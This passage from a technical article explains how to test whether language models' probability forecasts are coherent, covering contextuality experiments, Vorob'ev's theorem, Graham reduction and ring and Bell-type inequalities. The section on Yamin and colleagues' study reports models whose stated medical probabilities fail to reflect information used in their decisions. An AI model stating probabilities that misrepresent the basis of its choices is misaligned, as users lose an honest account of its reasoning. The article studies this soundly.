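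They also examined 73 pairs of poll questions asked in both orders, 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip", and several experiments on perception. They found no convincing case that shifts could not explain, and suggested that the same might be true of human behaviour in general.

### Conflicts that remain after the correction

Later experiments found such cases. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, explain the idea with three questions about whether people like chocolate, fear pain and see a dentist regularly. Each person answers two of them. Suppose that half the people answer "yes" to each question, whichever other question they get, but nobody gives the same answer to both of their questions. The proportion of "yes" answers never shifts, yet no joint distribution fits, because three yes/no answers can't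 all differ from one another.

The forecasts about the three bills contain a milder version of this conflict. Each bill has a probability of 0.5 in both of its pairs, so there is no shift to subtract. The bills in each pair have different outcomes with probability 0.8, so each average product is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. All three signs can be reversed, so S is 1.8. The limit for three questions is 1 instead of 2, which makes the corrected value 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so these forecasts would count as contextual.

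In *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017), Víctor Cervantes and Ehtibar Dzhafarov found the first clear case in people using Hans Christian Andersen's story. Participants had to choose a character and a matching characteristic from the story, in which the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil and the Old Finn Woman is unattractive and kind. The story tied the two choices together so strongly that shifts could not explain the results. Basieva and colleagues found the same in similar experiments. They note that ordinary psychological models can produce such results, so finding them does not show that people think in a quantum way.

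There is also some evidence of this in language models. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) used BERT, an older language model, to calculate probabilities for sentences built from the Simple English Wikipedia, and allowed for shifts in two ways. One method found 77,118 contextual cases, and the other, which Dzhafarov helped develop, found 36,938,948. The difference suggests that the amount of contextuality found depends heavily on the method used to correct for shifts.

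Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) tested 32 newer models in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. They gave four separate instances of a model the same ambiguous sentence, with words such as "bank" and "bat", and assigned each instance a different persona, such as a foreign surgeon, a bus driver, a sales executive or someone haunted by past mistakes. A second query sorted each instance's interpretations into the words' most common meanings. Of 1,621 scores from about 32,700 trials, 577 (35.6%) were above 2, and the highest was 4. An earlier version of the test, in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2025), produced averages from 1.2 to 2.8.

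Agostino and colleagues take this as evidence that models create meaning as they interpret a sentence, instead of retrieving an existing one. But their design makes scores above 2 puzzling. The four instances could not see one another's personas. If each trial used one answer from each instance, those four answers would determine all four products, and the trial's total would be exactly 2 or −2. No average of such totals can be above 2, so the higher scores would have to come from the way the researchers calculated them. If they used different answers for different pairs, chance could explain many of the high scores, since each was based on only ten trials and every model's scores were concentrated near 2.

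These experiments measured how often a model chose a word or a meaning, or the probabilities it gave to pieces of text, rather than forecasts. They do suggest that a sensible first test of forecasts is to ask the same question beside different questions and compare the answers. If the answers differ, this simple local check is enough to detect the problem, and a test of the whole set can only show how serious it is. If they agree, a Bell-type violation shows that each small group of answers is consistent on its own, but the groups don't fit together.

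Coherence tests also remain meaningful when a model's forecasts depend on context. Andrews and Sarkar found that even a remark about a phone battery changed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, so the model has no single probability that holds in every conversation. But a model with a fixed prompt gives a definite set of answers, and people who combine those answers need to know whether they contradict one another.

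### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A model's stated probabilities could be perfectly coherent and still have little to do with its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning effort. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the condition in one session and for a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

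Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in some but not others. If the 30% reflects all the information the model used, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common among the patients the model diagnosed, the model must have used information that the stated probability didn't reflect. This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

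All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. The failures were small for the strongest models. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A model can fail without hiding what it believes. For example, if it rounds 27% and 33% to 30%, its stated probability leaves out information that could affect its decisions.

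Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task. The other six results were inconclusive.

Finally, they ran a coherence check much like ExpEvidence, comparing the probability of a condition with the weighted average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Extending the check to the whole set would not remove this mismatch, because local and whole-set tests both use only stated probabilities. This matters mainly when the model makes the decision itself, rather than just giving someone a forecast. The test by Echenique and Saito that Andrews describes would be more useful in that case, since it covers beliefs and preferences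 together.

### Goldstein's argument that language models must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models can't be coherent because of the way they produce text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, then either picks the most likely word or samples from them. Goldstein points out that a model asked for the probability of an event is therefore predicting which number is likely to come next in the text, which is different from estimating how likely the event is.

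His example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is undecided between three hypotheses about their probabilities, each of which is coherent.

| | Weight the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

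Hypothesis 1 is the most likely, so the model uses its probabilities for A and for B. But the other two hypotheses both put "A or B" at 30%, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model answers 30% there. If each winning bet pays $100, the model would buy A for $30 and B for $40, and sell "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could give the weighted averages, which are coherent.

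Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB, and CBA. Its most likely answers are then A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with.

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different answers reflect one consistent view of the events, and that the model remains unsure which number to state. Goldstein defends the second assumption by pointing out that training discourages extreme certainty about the next word. This defence is weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer, because such a model could write down the three hypotheses, calculate the average, and then have little doubt about which number to give.

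His assumptions also imply that if a model samples its answers, averaging many answers to each question should give roughly 21%, 25% and 46%, and the incoherence should disappear. Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, so random sampling can't explain most of its incoherence. The model might still have been repeating its most likely answer each time, as in the table.

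Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid the problem within one conversation. If its earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are in the conversation, it can answer 70% for "A or B". He suggests that any coherent agent may therefore belong to a particular conversation and not to the underlying model. This fits the finding that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 stock questions together.

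The contradiction in his example involves only three forecasts, so a local check would find it. If he is right, no language model could reliably pass a local or global test when it answers each question separately, and a pass or fail result would not distinguish one model from another. The size of the incoherence would still distinguish them, as it did for the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

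## When agreement on small sets guarantees a joint distribution

For some sets of questions, if the forecasts pass the local checks, a joint distribution fits them all, so testing the whole set can't find any further incoherence. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, worked out exactly which sets have this property.

Suppose a forecaster gives a full distribution for each of several overlapping groups of questions, and any two distributions agree on the questions they share. If the groups are acyclic, meaning that they can be joined one at a time into a tree without loops, some joint distribution always fits them all. Otherwise, the distributions can agree on every overlap and still fit no joint distribution. In the example of the three bills, the pairs AB, BC and AC form a loop. Without AC, the other two pairs form a chain, so some joint distribution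 fits them.

Let X1, …, Xm be the groups of questions. For each group Xi, let Pi be a probability distribution over the combinations of answers to its questions. The distributions are pairwise consistent if, for every i and j, Pi and Pj give the same distribution for the questions that Xi and Xj share. Vorob'ev proved that the groups X1, …, Xm are acyclic if and only if every pairwise consistent family P1, …, Pm comes from one joint distribution.

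If the groups form a loop, forecasts that agree on the overlaps may still be coherent, but this is no longer guaranteed and depends on the probabilities themselves. Barbosa (2014) points out in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* that whether the groups are acyclic has nothing to do with those probabilities, so a tester can check for loops before asking a model anything.

### Graham reduction

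When every group is a pair, loops are easy to see. Draw a point for each question and a line for each pair, and look for a closed path. Larger groups need a more careful test. The standard one is a procedure that M. H. Graham described in 1979, which repeats two steps for as long as either is possible:

1. Delete any question that appears in only one group.
2. Delete any group that lies entirely inside another group.

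The groups are acyclic if nothing is left at the end. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and a computer can finish quickly even with many questions. For a chain of four questions, the reduction goes as follows.

| Step | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Start | {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} |
| Delete questions A and D, which each appear in only one group | {B}, {B, C}, {C} |
| Delete groups {B} and {C}, which lie inside {B, C} | {B, C} |
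| Delete questions B and C, which now appear in only one group | None |

The procedure can't start on the triangle {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C}, because every question appears in two groups and no group is contained in another.

Larger groups can also contain a hidden triangle. In *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*, Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016) reduce a set of three groups covering six questions, A to F. The first step deletes A, D and F, which leaves the triangle {B, C}, {B, E}, {C, E}. They then add the group {B, C, E} to the original three and start again. The three pairs now lie inside the new group, so the second step deletes them and the reduction continues until nothing is left.

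### Gluing two groups together

One half of the theorem has a short proof, which also shows how to build the joint distribution. Take two groups, {A, B} and {B, C}, that agree on the probability of B. Let a, b and c stand for particular answers to the three questions, and define

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b),

with the value 0 wherever P(b) is 0. This amounts to drawing answers to A and B from the first distribution, then drawing an answer to C from the second distribution, given the answer to B.

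None of these probabilities is negative. For fixed a and b, summing them over the answers to C turns P(b, c) into P(b), which cancels the denominator and leaves P(a, b). For fixed b and c, summing them over the answers to A turns P(a, b) into the same P(b), because the groups agree on B, and leaves P(b, c). The new distribution therefore reproduces both original ones.

For the bills, P(B) is 0.5, and each pair has the weights 0.1 for both passing, 0.4 for only the first, 0.4 for only the second and 0.1 for neither. Gluing AB to BC gives these weights:

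| Bills that pass | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Only A and B | 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Only A and C | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Only B and C | 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Only A | 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Only B | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Only C | 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.08 |
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.02 |

Both A and C pass in the first and third rows, so P(AC) is 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34.

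Gluing picks the joint distribution in which A and C are independent once the outcome of B is known. The forecasts don't require this independence, and other joint distributions also fit the two pairs. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) proves that the glued distribution has the highest entropy of those that fit, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions to the forecasts.

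We can find every coherent value of P(AC) by treating the cases where B passes and where B fails separately. A and B both pass with probability 0.1, so all three pass with probability between 0 and 0.1. B fails with probability 0.5. The probability that A passes and B fails is 0.4, and the same is true for C, so A and C both pass while B fails with probability between 0.3 and 0.4. The two cases don't constrain each other, so P(AC) can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The model in the example gave 0.1, which no joint distribution can match.

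### From two groups to many

The same method works for any acyclic set of groups. The groups can be ordered so that all the questions a new group shares with earlier groups appear together in one of those earlier groups. The distribution glued from the earlier groups reproduces that one group, which agrees with the new group on the questions they share. The glued distribution therefore agrees with the new group on those questions too, so we can glue the new group on and repeat until no groups are left.

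This fails for the triangle. After {A, B} and {B, C} are glued together, the remaining group, {A, C}, shares A with the first and C with the second, but neither contains both. The glued distribution already sets P(AC) to 0.34, and the third group's value for P(AC) need not match.

Acyclic sets also avoid the problem of size. Thirty yes/no questions have over a billion atoms, but if they form a chain of 29 pairs, the tester only has to check that each pair has a valid distribution and make 28 comparisons to check that neighbouring pairs agree on the question they share.

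### Why every loop has a counterexample

The other half of the theorem requires a set of contradictory distributions for every arrangement that isn't acyclic. For a loop of pairs, one such set gives every question a probability of 0.5 and makes neighbours always have the same answer, except for one pair whose answers always differ. With four questions, A matches B, B matches C and C matches D, but D differs from A. The pairs' distributions agree on the probability of each question, but no atom satisfies all four conditions. The same construction works for any loop of three or more questions.

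Versions of the theorem in physics may mention only loops of four or more. Xu and Cabello (2018), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility*, use such a version because they study ideal measurements, where any three measurements can all be made together if each pair can. A triangle then counts as one group of three with its own joint distribution. Forecasts for AB, BC and AC don't include a forecast for ABC, so a triangle of forecasts counts as a loop.

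Larger groups can also be pairwise consistent without having a joint distribution. Suppose four questions each have three possible answers, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and we form all four groups of three questions. In three of the groups, the answers always add up to a multiple of 3, and every such combination is equally likely. In the fourth group, they always add up to one more than a multiple of 3, again with every such combination equally likely. Any two groups share two questions, and both groups give all nine combinations of answers to those questions the same probability, so the groups are pairwise consistent.

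Each question appears in three groups, so the sum of the four totals is always a multiple of 3. If an atom satisfied all four conditions, that sum would be one more than a multiple of 3, so no such atom exists.

Atserias and Kolaitis adapted this construction from G. S. Tseitin's 1968 work on logic. They show that these two patterns are enough. In any arrangement that isn't acyclic, deleting some questions and any redundant groups leaves either a loop of pairs or a set in which each group omits exactly one question. They then put the deleted questions back and give one answer to each probability 1, so that these questions can't affect the contradiction.

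### Game theory and databases

Vorob'ev wrote that the theorem was important for game theory. He used loops of pairs as counterexamples in his proof, but stated his condition without mentioning them. He called an arrangement "regular" if repeatedly removing points that belong to only one of its largest groups eventually leaves nothing. This is much the same idea as Graham's.

Two decades later, database researchers found the same condition. Suppose a company has one table of employees and their projects, another of projects and their offices, and a third of employees and their offices. The researchers wanted to know when a master table could produce all the smaller ones by leaving out columns. In 1983 Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that agreement between every two tables guarantees a master table exactly when the groups of columns are acyclic. They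 were apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work, according to Atserias and Kolaitis.

Atserias and Kolaitis proved a theorem that includes both results. They attach a value to each row of a table. If the values are true or false, they show which rows an ordinary table contains. If the values are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the table is a probability distribution. They also proved that Vorob'ev's regular arrangements are the acyclic ones. Earlier writers had mentioned this, but Atserias and Kolaitis could not find a published proof.

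The result also holds for tables of whole-number counts, such as the numbers of patients with different combinations of symptoms. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that a computer can quickly decide whether such tables fit together for any fixed acyclic arrangement, but that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed arrangement with a loop, even a triangle.

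### What the theorem requires of a forecaster

Vorob'ev's theorem needs a full distribution for every group, while language models usually give separate probabilities for separate events. Without full distributions, even forecasts on a chain can pass local checks and still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to A and B both happening, 0 to B and C having different outcomes, and 0.5 to D happening without C. Any two of these forecasts are coherent, but all three together are not, because the first requires the probability of B to be at least 0.7, the second requires B and C to be equally likely, and the third requires the probability of C to be at most 0.5. If the model also had to give probabilities for B and C on their own, a local check would find the contradiction.

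For two yes/no questions, the forecasts P(A), P(B) and P(AB) determine the full distribution. Three yes/no questions need seven forecasts, and two questions with four answers each need 15. So even a group with few questions can need a check on many forecasts. The two stocks in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment form a single group, which is trivially acyclic, but some of the checks on it need five forecasts.

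The groups must also include every logical relation between the questions. Suppose candidates A, B and C are running for one office, and a model gives each a 40% chance. It also gives no chance to A and B both winning, or to B and C both winning. The pairs {A, B} and {B, C} form a chain, so gluing works. But the glued distribution allows A and C to win together, which is impossible. Ruling this out requires adding the group {A, C}, which turns the chain into a loop.

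Exact agreement on shared questions is perhaps the least realistic requirement. Given how much irrelevant remarks affected the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, a model may well give B a probability of 0.50 when asked about it alongside A and 0.52 when asked about it alongside C. Strictly speaking, no joint distribution fits both answers.

In a tree of yes/no pairs, though, small disagreements need only small corrections. If the stated probabilities for each question never differ by more than 0.02, the tester can replace them with the midpoint of their range, which moves each by at most 0.01. The limits on the probability that both events in a pair happen then move by at most 0.02, so no forecast has to change by more than 0.02. This doesn't hold for loops, since the forecasts about the three bills agree exactly on every shared question, but at least one of them still has to change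 by 1/30.

### Designing acyclic question sets

A tester can avoid disagreement on shared questions by asking for each single probability only once. *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* notes that, on a tree, single and pair probabilities that satisfy the local conditions always come from a joint distribution. So if the questions form a tree, the And check that Paleka and colleagues use is a complete test of the whole set when applied to each linked pair. But the tester can't then learn whether the model's answer to a shared question depends on what else the prompt mentions.

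To build a tree, the tester can start with one question, such as whether a country will enter a recession, and link each new question to exactly one earlier question. The tester could pair the recession question with one about unemployment and another about bankruptcies, then pair the unemployment question with one about a rise in unemployment benefits. Larger groups are also possible, as long as the questions each new group shares with earlier groups all appear together in one of those earlier groups.

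If a set already contains a loop, the tester can add larger groups to fill it in. For the three bills, the tester asks about all three together. For four questions in a loop, the groups {A, B, C} and {A, C, D} are enough. A loop of 30 questions takes 28 groups of three, which require 115 forecasts in total (30 for single events, 57 for pairs and 28 for triples). But if the tester wants forecasts for all 435 pairs of 30 questions, any acyclic arrangement containing those pairs must include a group of all 30 questions, which again means a billion atoms.

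Removing a group can also make an acyclic collection cyclic. The groups {A, B, C}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} are acyclic because the three pairs lie inside the first group. If the model's answers about all three questions together are unusable and the tester discards them, the remaining pairs form a triangle, which is cyclic. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) discusses a stricter condition, beta-acyclicity, which requires every selection of the groups to be acyclic. A tester who expects missing answers would do better to use groups that meet this condition, such as trees of pairs.

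A complete test of an acyclic set doesn't cover questions outside it. A tree of pairs on 30 questions contains 29 of the 435 possible pairs, and the model might give contradictory answers to the other 406. Testing many different trees separately doesn't solve this. With the three bills, a tester could ask about AB and BC, then BC and AC, then AB and AC, and the model would pass all three tests even though its forecasts are incoherent together. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which checks models' probabilities for pairs of statements and the conditionals that connect them, acknowledges that passing separately on each pair doesn't establish that one joint distribution fits them all. To find such a contradiction, the tester has to test all the pairs in the loop together.

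## How incoherence passes every small check

The forecasts about the three bills form the smallest possible loop, and no check on a single pair of bills reveals the contradiction. A real test would need more than those six probabilities, because most of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use also require forecasts such as "A or B" or "B given A". Each extra question creates another chance for a model's forecasts to conflict, but in this case the extra forecasts don't help reveal the contradiction.

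### The ten checks applied to the three bills

Suppose the model answers each extra question consistently with its forecasts for that pair. It gave each bill a probability of 0.5 and each pair 0.1, so it gives "A or B" a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. It gives B a probability of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if A passes. Its forecasts imply a 0.4 probability that B passes without A, so it gives B a probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 if A fails. One check also needs forecasts about all three bills, so suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.2 if A and B both pass, and a probability of 0.02 that all three pass.

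| Check | The model's forecasts |
|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence (if A and B both pass, A passes) | 0.1 ≤ 0.5 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.9 ≤ 1 |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9 + 0.1 |
| But | 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4 |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 |

The forecasts pass every check exactly, so a trader can't make a guaranteed profit on any group, and the forecasts would still pass under a stricter threshold. The numbers for BC and AC are the same. CondCond, the only check that involves a third bill, doesn't compare the probability of all three passing with the forecasts for BC and AC.

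The standard formula for the probability that at least one of three events happens does use all the pairs. It is called inclusion–exclusion:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(AB) − P(BC) − P(AC) + P(ABC).

Here it gives 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.02 = 1.22, or a 122% chance that at least one bill passes. A different forecast for P(ABC) wouldn't make the forecasts coherent, because P(ABC) can't be negative and the total is therefore at least 1.2.

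The ten formulas could have caught this if the tester had applied them to different questions. Suppose the tester asks for the probability that C passes along with at least one of A and B. The And check on "A or B" and C requires an answer of at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. But the same event can be written as "A and C both pass, or B and C both pass", and the Or check limits that to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so no answer satisfies both checks. Paleka and colleagues combine only two base questions at a time, or three for CondCond, so their test wouldn't normally include this question.

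### A rule for rings of questions

The same kind of contradiction can occur in a longer loop, where any number of yes/no questions are arranged in a ring, with a forecast for each question and for each pair of neighbours. The useful quantity for each pair is the probability that their answers differ, which is P(A) + P(B) − 2P(AB). For each pair of bills, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8.

If we pick any atom and go once around the ring, the answer must change on an even number of links, because we end at the question where we started. *Cut Polytopes of Minor-free Graphs* (2019) uses the same fact for networks in general. If we divide a network's points into two groups, every closed loop crosses between the groups an even number of times.

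Choose an odd number of links, k. If the answer changes on all k of them, it must also change on at least one other link, since the total can't be odd. The number of changes on the chosen links minus the number on the other links is therefore at most k − 1 in every atom. Any joint distribution averages over atoms, so for every odd set of links,

(the sum of the disagreement probabilities on the chosen links) − (the sum on the other links) ≤ k − 1.

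For the bills, choosing all three links gives 2.4, which exceeds the limit of 2. Choosing one link gives 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, which is well below the limit of 0.

A ring of n questions has 2^(n − 1) odd sets of links, each giving one inequality. Araújo, Quintino and colleagues (2012), in *All noncontextuality inequalities for the n-cycle scenario*, proved that this list is complete, meaning that some joint distribution fits all the forecasts if each pair is coherent, the pairs agree on the questions they share, and every ring inequality holds. Kujala, Dzhafarov and Larsson (2014), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Extended Noncontextuality*, derived the same condition as a special case of a theorem that also covers questions whose answers shift from one pair to another.

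In their proof, Araújo and colleagues add a hypothetical forecast for two questions that aren't neighbours, which splits the ring into a triangle and a shorter ring. If some value of this forecast satisfies the inequalities for both parts, each part has a joint distribution. The two distributions agree on the pair of questions they share, so they can be combined into one for the whole ring. Repeating the split reduces any ring to triangles.

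A ring of ten has 512 inequalities, but a tester doesn't have to try them all. Lee (2026), in *Exact volume computation for Boolean quadric polytopes of series-parallel graphs*, writes the rule in a more convenient form. If d is the disagreement probability of a link, the link contributes 1 − d if it is in the chosen set and d if it isn't, and the contributions must total at least 1. The tester can find the smallest total by choosing every link with d above 0.5. If that gives an even number of links, the tester takes the link whose d is closest to 0.5 and adds it to the set, or removes it if it is already there.

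### The Suppes–Zanotti condition

The philosopher Patrick Suppes and the mathematician Mario Zanotti worked out the rule for three questions in 1981. They coded the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and used the average product of each pair of answers. *Against identification of contextuality with violation of the Bell inequalities* (2021) spells out their assumptions, which are that each answer averages zero (so each question has a probability of 0.5) and that the pairs agree on the questions they share. A joint distribution then exists exactly when

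−1 ≤ (the sum of the three average products) ≤ 1 + 2 × (the smallest of the three).

The left side means the three disagreement probabilities add up to at most 2. The right side means the largest of them is no more than the sum of the other two. For the bills, the sum in the middle of the inequality is −1.8, so the forecasts violate the left side.

*Quantum violation of the Suppes-Zanotti inequalities and "contextuality"* (2021) derives these limits from a list of the eight atoms. The atoms give only four patterns of disagreement, because either all three questions have the same answer or one differs from the other two. If we write each pattern as a list of zeros and ones for the three links, the four patterns are the corners of a tetrahedron, and its four faces correspond to the four ring inequalities.

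### Ten links that fit nine at a time

Suppose a model forecasts whether a central bank's interest rate will be above 4% at the end of each of the next ten months. It gives every month a probability of 0.5. It gives only a 0.05 chance that the answer differs between any two neighbouring months, as would be expected if rates move slowly. But it gives a 0.60 chance that the answer differs between the first and tenth months.

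Each pair is coherent. For neighbouring months, the probability is 0.475 that the rate is above 4% in both, 0.475 that it is in neither, 0.025 that it is in only the earlier month, and 0.025 that it is in only the later one. For the first and tenth months, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, and 0.3. Both of a month's pairs also give the same probability, 0.5, that the rate is above 4% in that month.

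If the first and tenth months have different answers, the answer must change between some pair of consecutive months. There are nine such pairs, each with a 0.05 probability of a change, so the probability that the first and tenth months differ is at most 0.45. The model's forecast of 0.60 exceeds that limit by 0.15, which breaks the ring rule.

Dropping any one link turns the ring into a chain, and by Vorob'ev's theorem some joint distribution fits the remaining forecasts. Without the forecast for the first and tenth months, the others allow those two months to differ with a probability of up to 0.45. Without the forecast for months four and five, for example, the others require those two months to differ with a probability of at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. No particular link is the wrong one, and a tester who checked any nine links together would find no inconsistency.

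Even a test of the whole ring must be sensitive to detect this. A trader who could bet on all 20 forecasts in the logarithmic market that Paleka and colleagues use would make a guaranteed profit of only about 0.0006, far below their threshold of 0.01. The contradiction looks large when it falls on one link, but changing 18 of the 20 forecasts by about 0.4 percentage points each is enough to make them coherent.

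### Bell's inequality as a ring of four

The most famous of these inequalities comes from physics. In 1964 John Bell asked whether the results of measurements on two separated particles could come from properties the particles already had. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published CHSH, the version that physicists usually test.

Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each have a particle to measure. Alice chooses between measurements A1 and A2, and Bob chooses between B1 and B2. Every measurement has two possible results. Each experimenter can make only one measurement at a time, so the experiment produces results for four pairs, which form a ring: A1 with B1, B1 with A2, A2 with B2, and B2 with A1.

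The first three pairs can't all agree while the last pair disagrees, because three agreements would give A1 and B2 the same result. At most three of these four statements can therefore be true in any atom, so their probabilities add up to at most 3 under any joint distribution. This is the ring rule for one chosen link, written with agreement on the other three.

Quantum mechanics allows a higher total. The results of Araújo and colleagues give these limits:

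| What the four pairs must satisfy | Highest possible total |
|---|---|
| One joint distribution fits all four pairs | 3 |
| The results come from quantum measurements | 2 + √2, or about 3.41 |
| The pairs only have to agree on the measurements they share | 4 |

At the quantum limit, each of the four statements can be true about 85% of the time, whereas a joint distribution allows an average of at most 75%. In experiments, the four probabilities have added up to more than 3, which is why physicists reject at least one of Bell's assumptions about how the particles get their properties. The tests on ChatGPT and Gemini with animals and sounds used the same ring of four, but on a scale where the joint-distribution limit is 2 instead of 3 and the maximum is still 4.

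The philosopher Arthur Fine proved that the CHSH inequalities are also sufficient for a joint distribution to exist. A ring of four measurements has eight odd sets of links and so eight inequalities. If all eight hold, and the pairs agree on the measurements they share, then all four measurements have a joint distribution. Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, calls this the striking part, since it was already well known that a joint distribution must satisfy the inequalities. Fine's proof splits the ring into two triangles, and Araújo and colleagues extended it to longer rings.

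The ring rule comes from counting how often answers change around a loop. It applies to printed statistics as well as to particles, so nothing here assumes that AI systems are quantum. *Contextuality versus Incompatibility* (2020) likewise says the Suppes–Zanotti inequality "has nothing to do with quantum mechanics" and matches one that Boole derived. The quantum limit of 3.41 doesn't apply to a forecaster, so a language model can reach 4 by writing down the right numbers.

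*Coherence and contextuality as quantum resources* (2025) lists no quantum violation for a triangle, because three ideal measurements that can be made in pairs can also be made all together. The forecasts about the three bills therefore break a limit that no such experiment could break. The model gave six probabilities that are inconsistent when taken together, which is enough to explain this.

### Networks with several loops

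Most real sets of questions contain many loops that share questions. Even if every loop satisfies the ring rule, the whole set may be incoherent, depending on the shape of the network.

Manfred Padberg showed in 1989 that the ring inequalities and the conditions on each pair are sufficient for series-parallel networks. As Lee explains, these are the networks that can't be reduced to four questions, all linked to one another, by deleting links and merging neighbouring questions. Networks that can be reduced this way need further inequalities. Series-parallel networks include single rings and any collection of rings that meet only at single questions.

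For example, a model might give each of four candidates for one office a 0.3 chance of winning, and zero chance that any two of them both win. Each link then has a disagreement probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Three of these add up to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2, and all the other ring inequalities hold too. The forecasts for any three candidates are coherent, with a total of 0.9. But the forecasts for all four total 1.2, which is incoherent because at most one candidate can win. To catch this, the tester needs a separate inequality, such as the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1.

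The limit is higher if the model gives only the probability that each pair disagrees, with no probabilities for single questions. Francisco Barahona and Ali Ridha Mahjoub studied this case in 1986. Ring inequalities, along with the requirement that each probability lie between 0 and 1, then guarantee coherence exactly when the network can't be reduced to five fully linked questions. In the election example, the disagreement probabilities of 0.6 are coherent by themselves. They fit a distribution that gives a total probability of 0.6 to atoms with two "yes" answers and 0.4 to atoms with one or three, spread evenly within each group. The contradiction appears only when the model also gives each candidate a 0.3 chance.

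The two limits differ by one question because a single probability can also be written as the probability that two answers differ. If we add an imaginary question whose answer is always "no", a candidate's probability of winning is the probability that the candidate's question and the imaginary one have different answers. Adding this question to four fully linked questions makes five fully linked questions. *Normality of cut polytopes of graphs is a minor closed property* (2009) uses the same construction, adding a point linked to all the others.

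Checking the ring inequalities is manageable even in a large network. If a model gives forecasts for all 435 pairs of 30 questions, every longer loop has a shortcut that divides it into smaller ones, so only the 4,060 triangles need checking, with four inequalities each. In a network with fewer links, a method from Barahona and Mahjoub avoids listing every loop by treating the contributions in Lee's version of the rule as distances and looking for a closed route shorter than 1. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a dense network is coherent.

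The ring rule is also limited to yes/no questions. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* describes three variables with values −1, 0 and 1 whose correlations break the Suppes–Zanotti limit even though they have a joint distribution. A tester could split a question with several answers into yes/no questions, but these would be linked and would often form the dense networks that need further inequalities.

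### Which loops are worth checking

Lee measured how much difference ring inequalities make by calculating volumes. These give the probability that a set of forecasts is incoherent when it is drawn at random from all those that pass the conditions on single pairs. The probability is one third for a triangle, about 6% for a ring of four, and less than one in a billion for a ring of ten. For a triangle in which every question has a probability of 0.5, it is two thirds.

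This suggests that a tester with limited time should start with triangles, though they are not always enough. Lee also shows that small losses from many longer loops can accumulate, and that in some networks of four-question rings, the ring inequalities rule out nearly everything the triangle inequalities allow.

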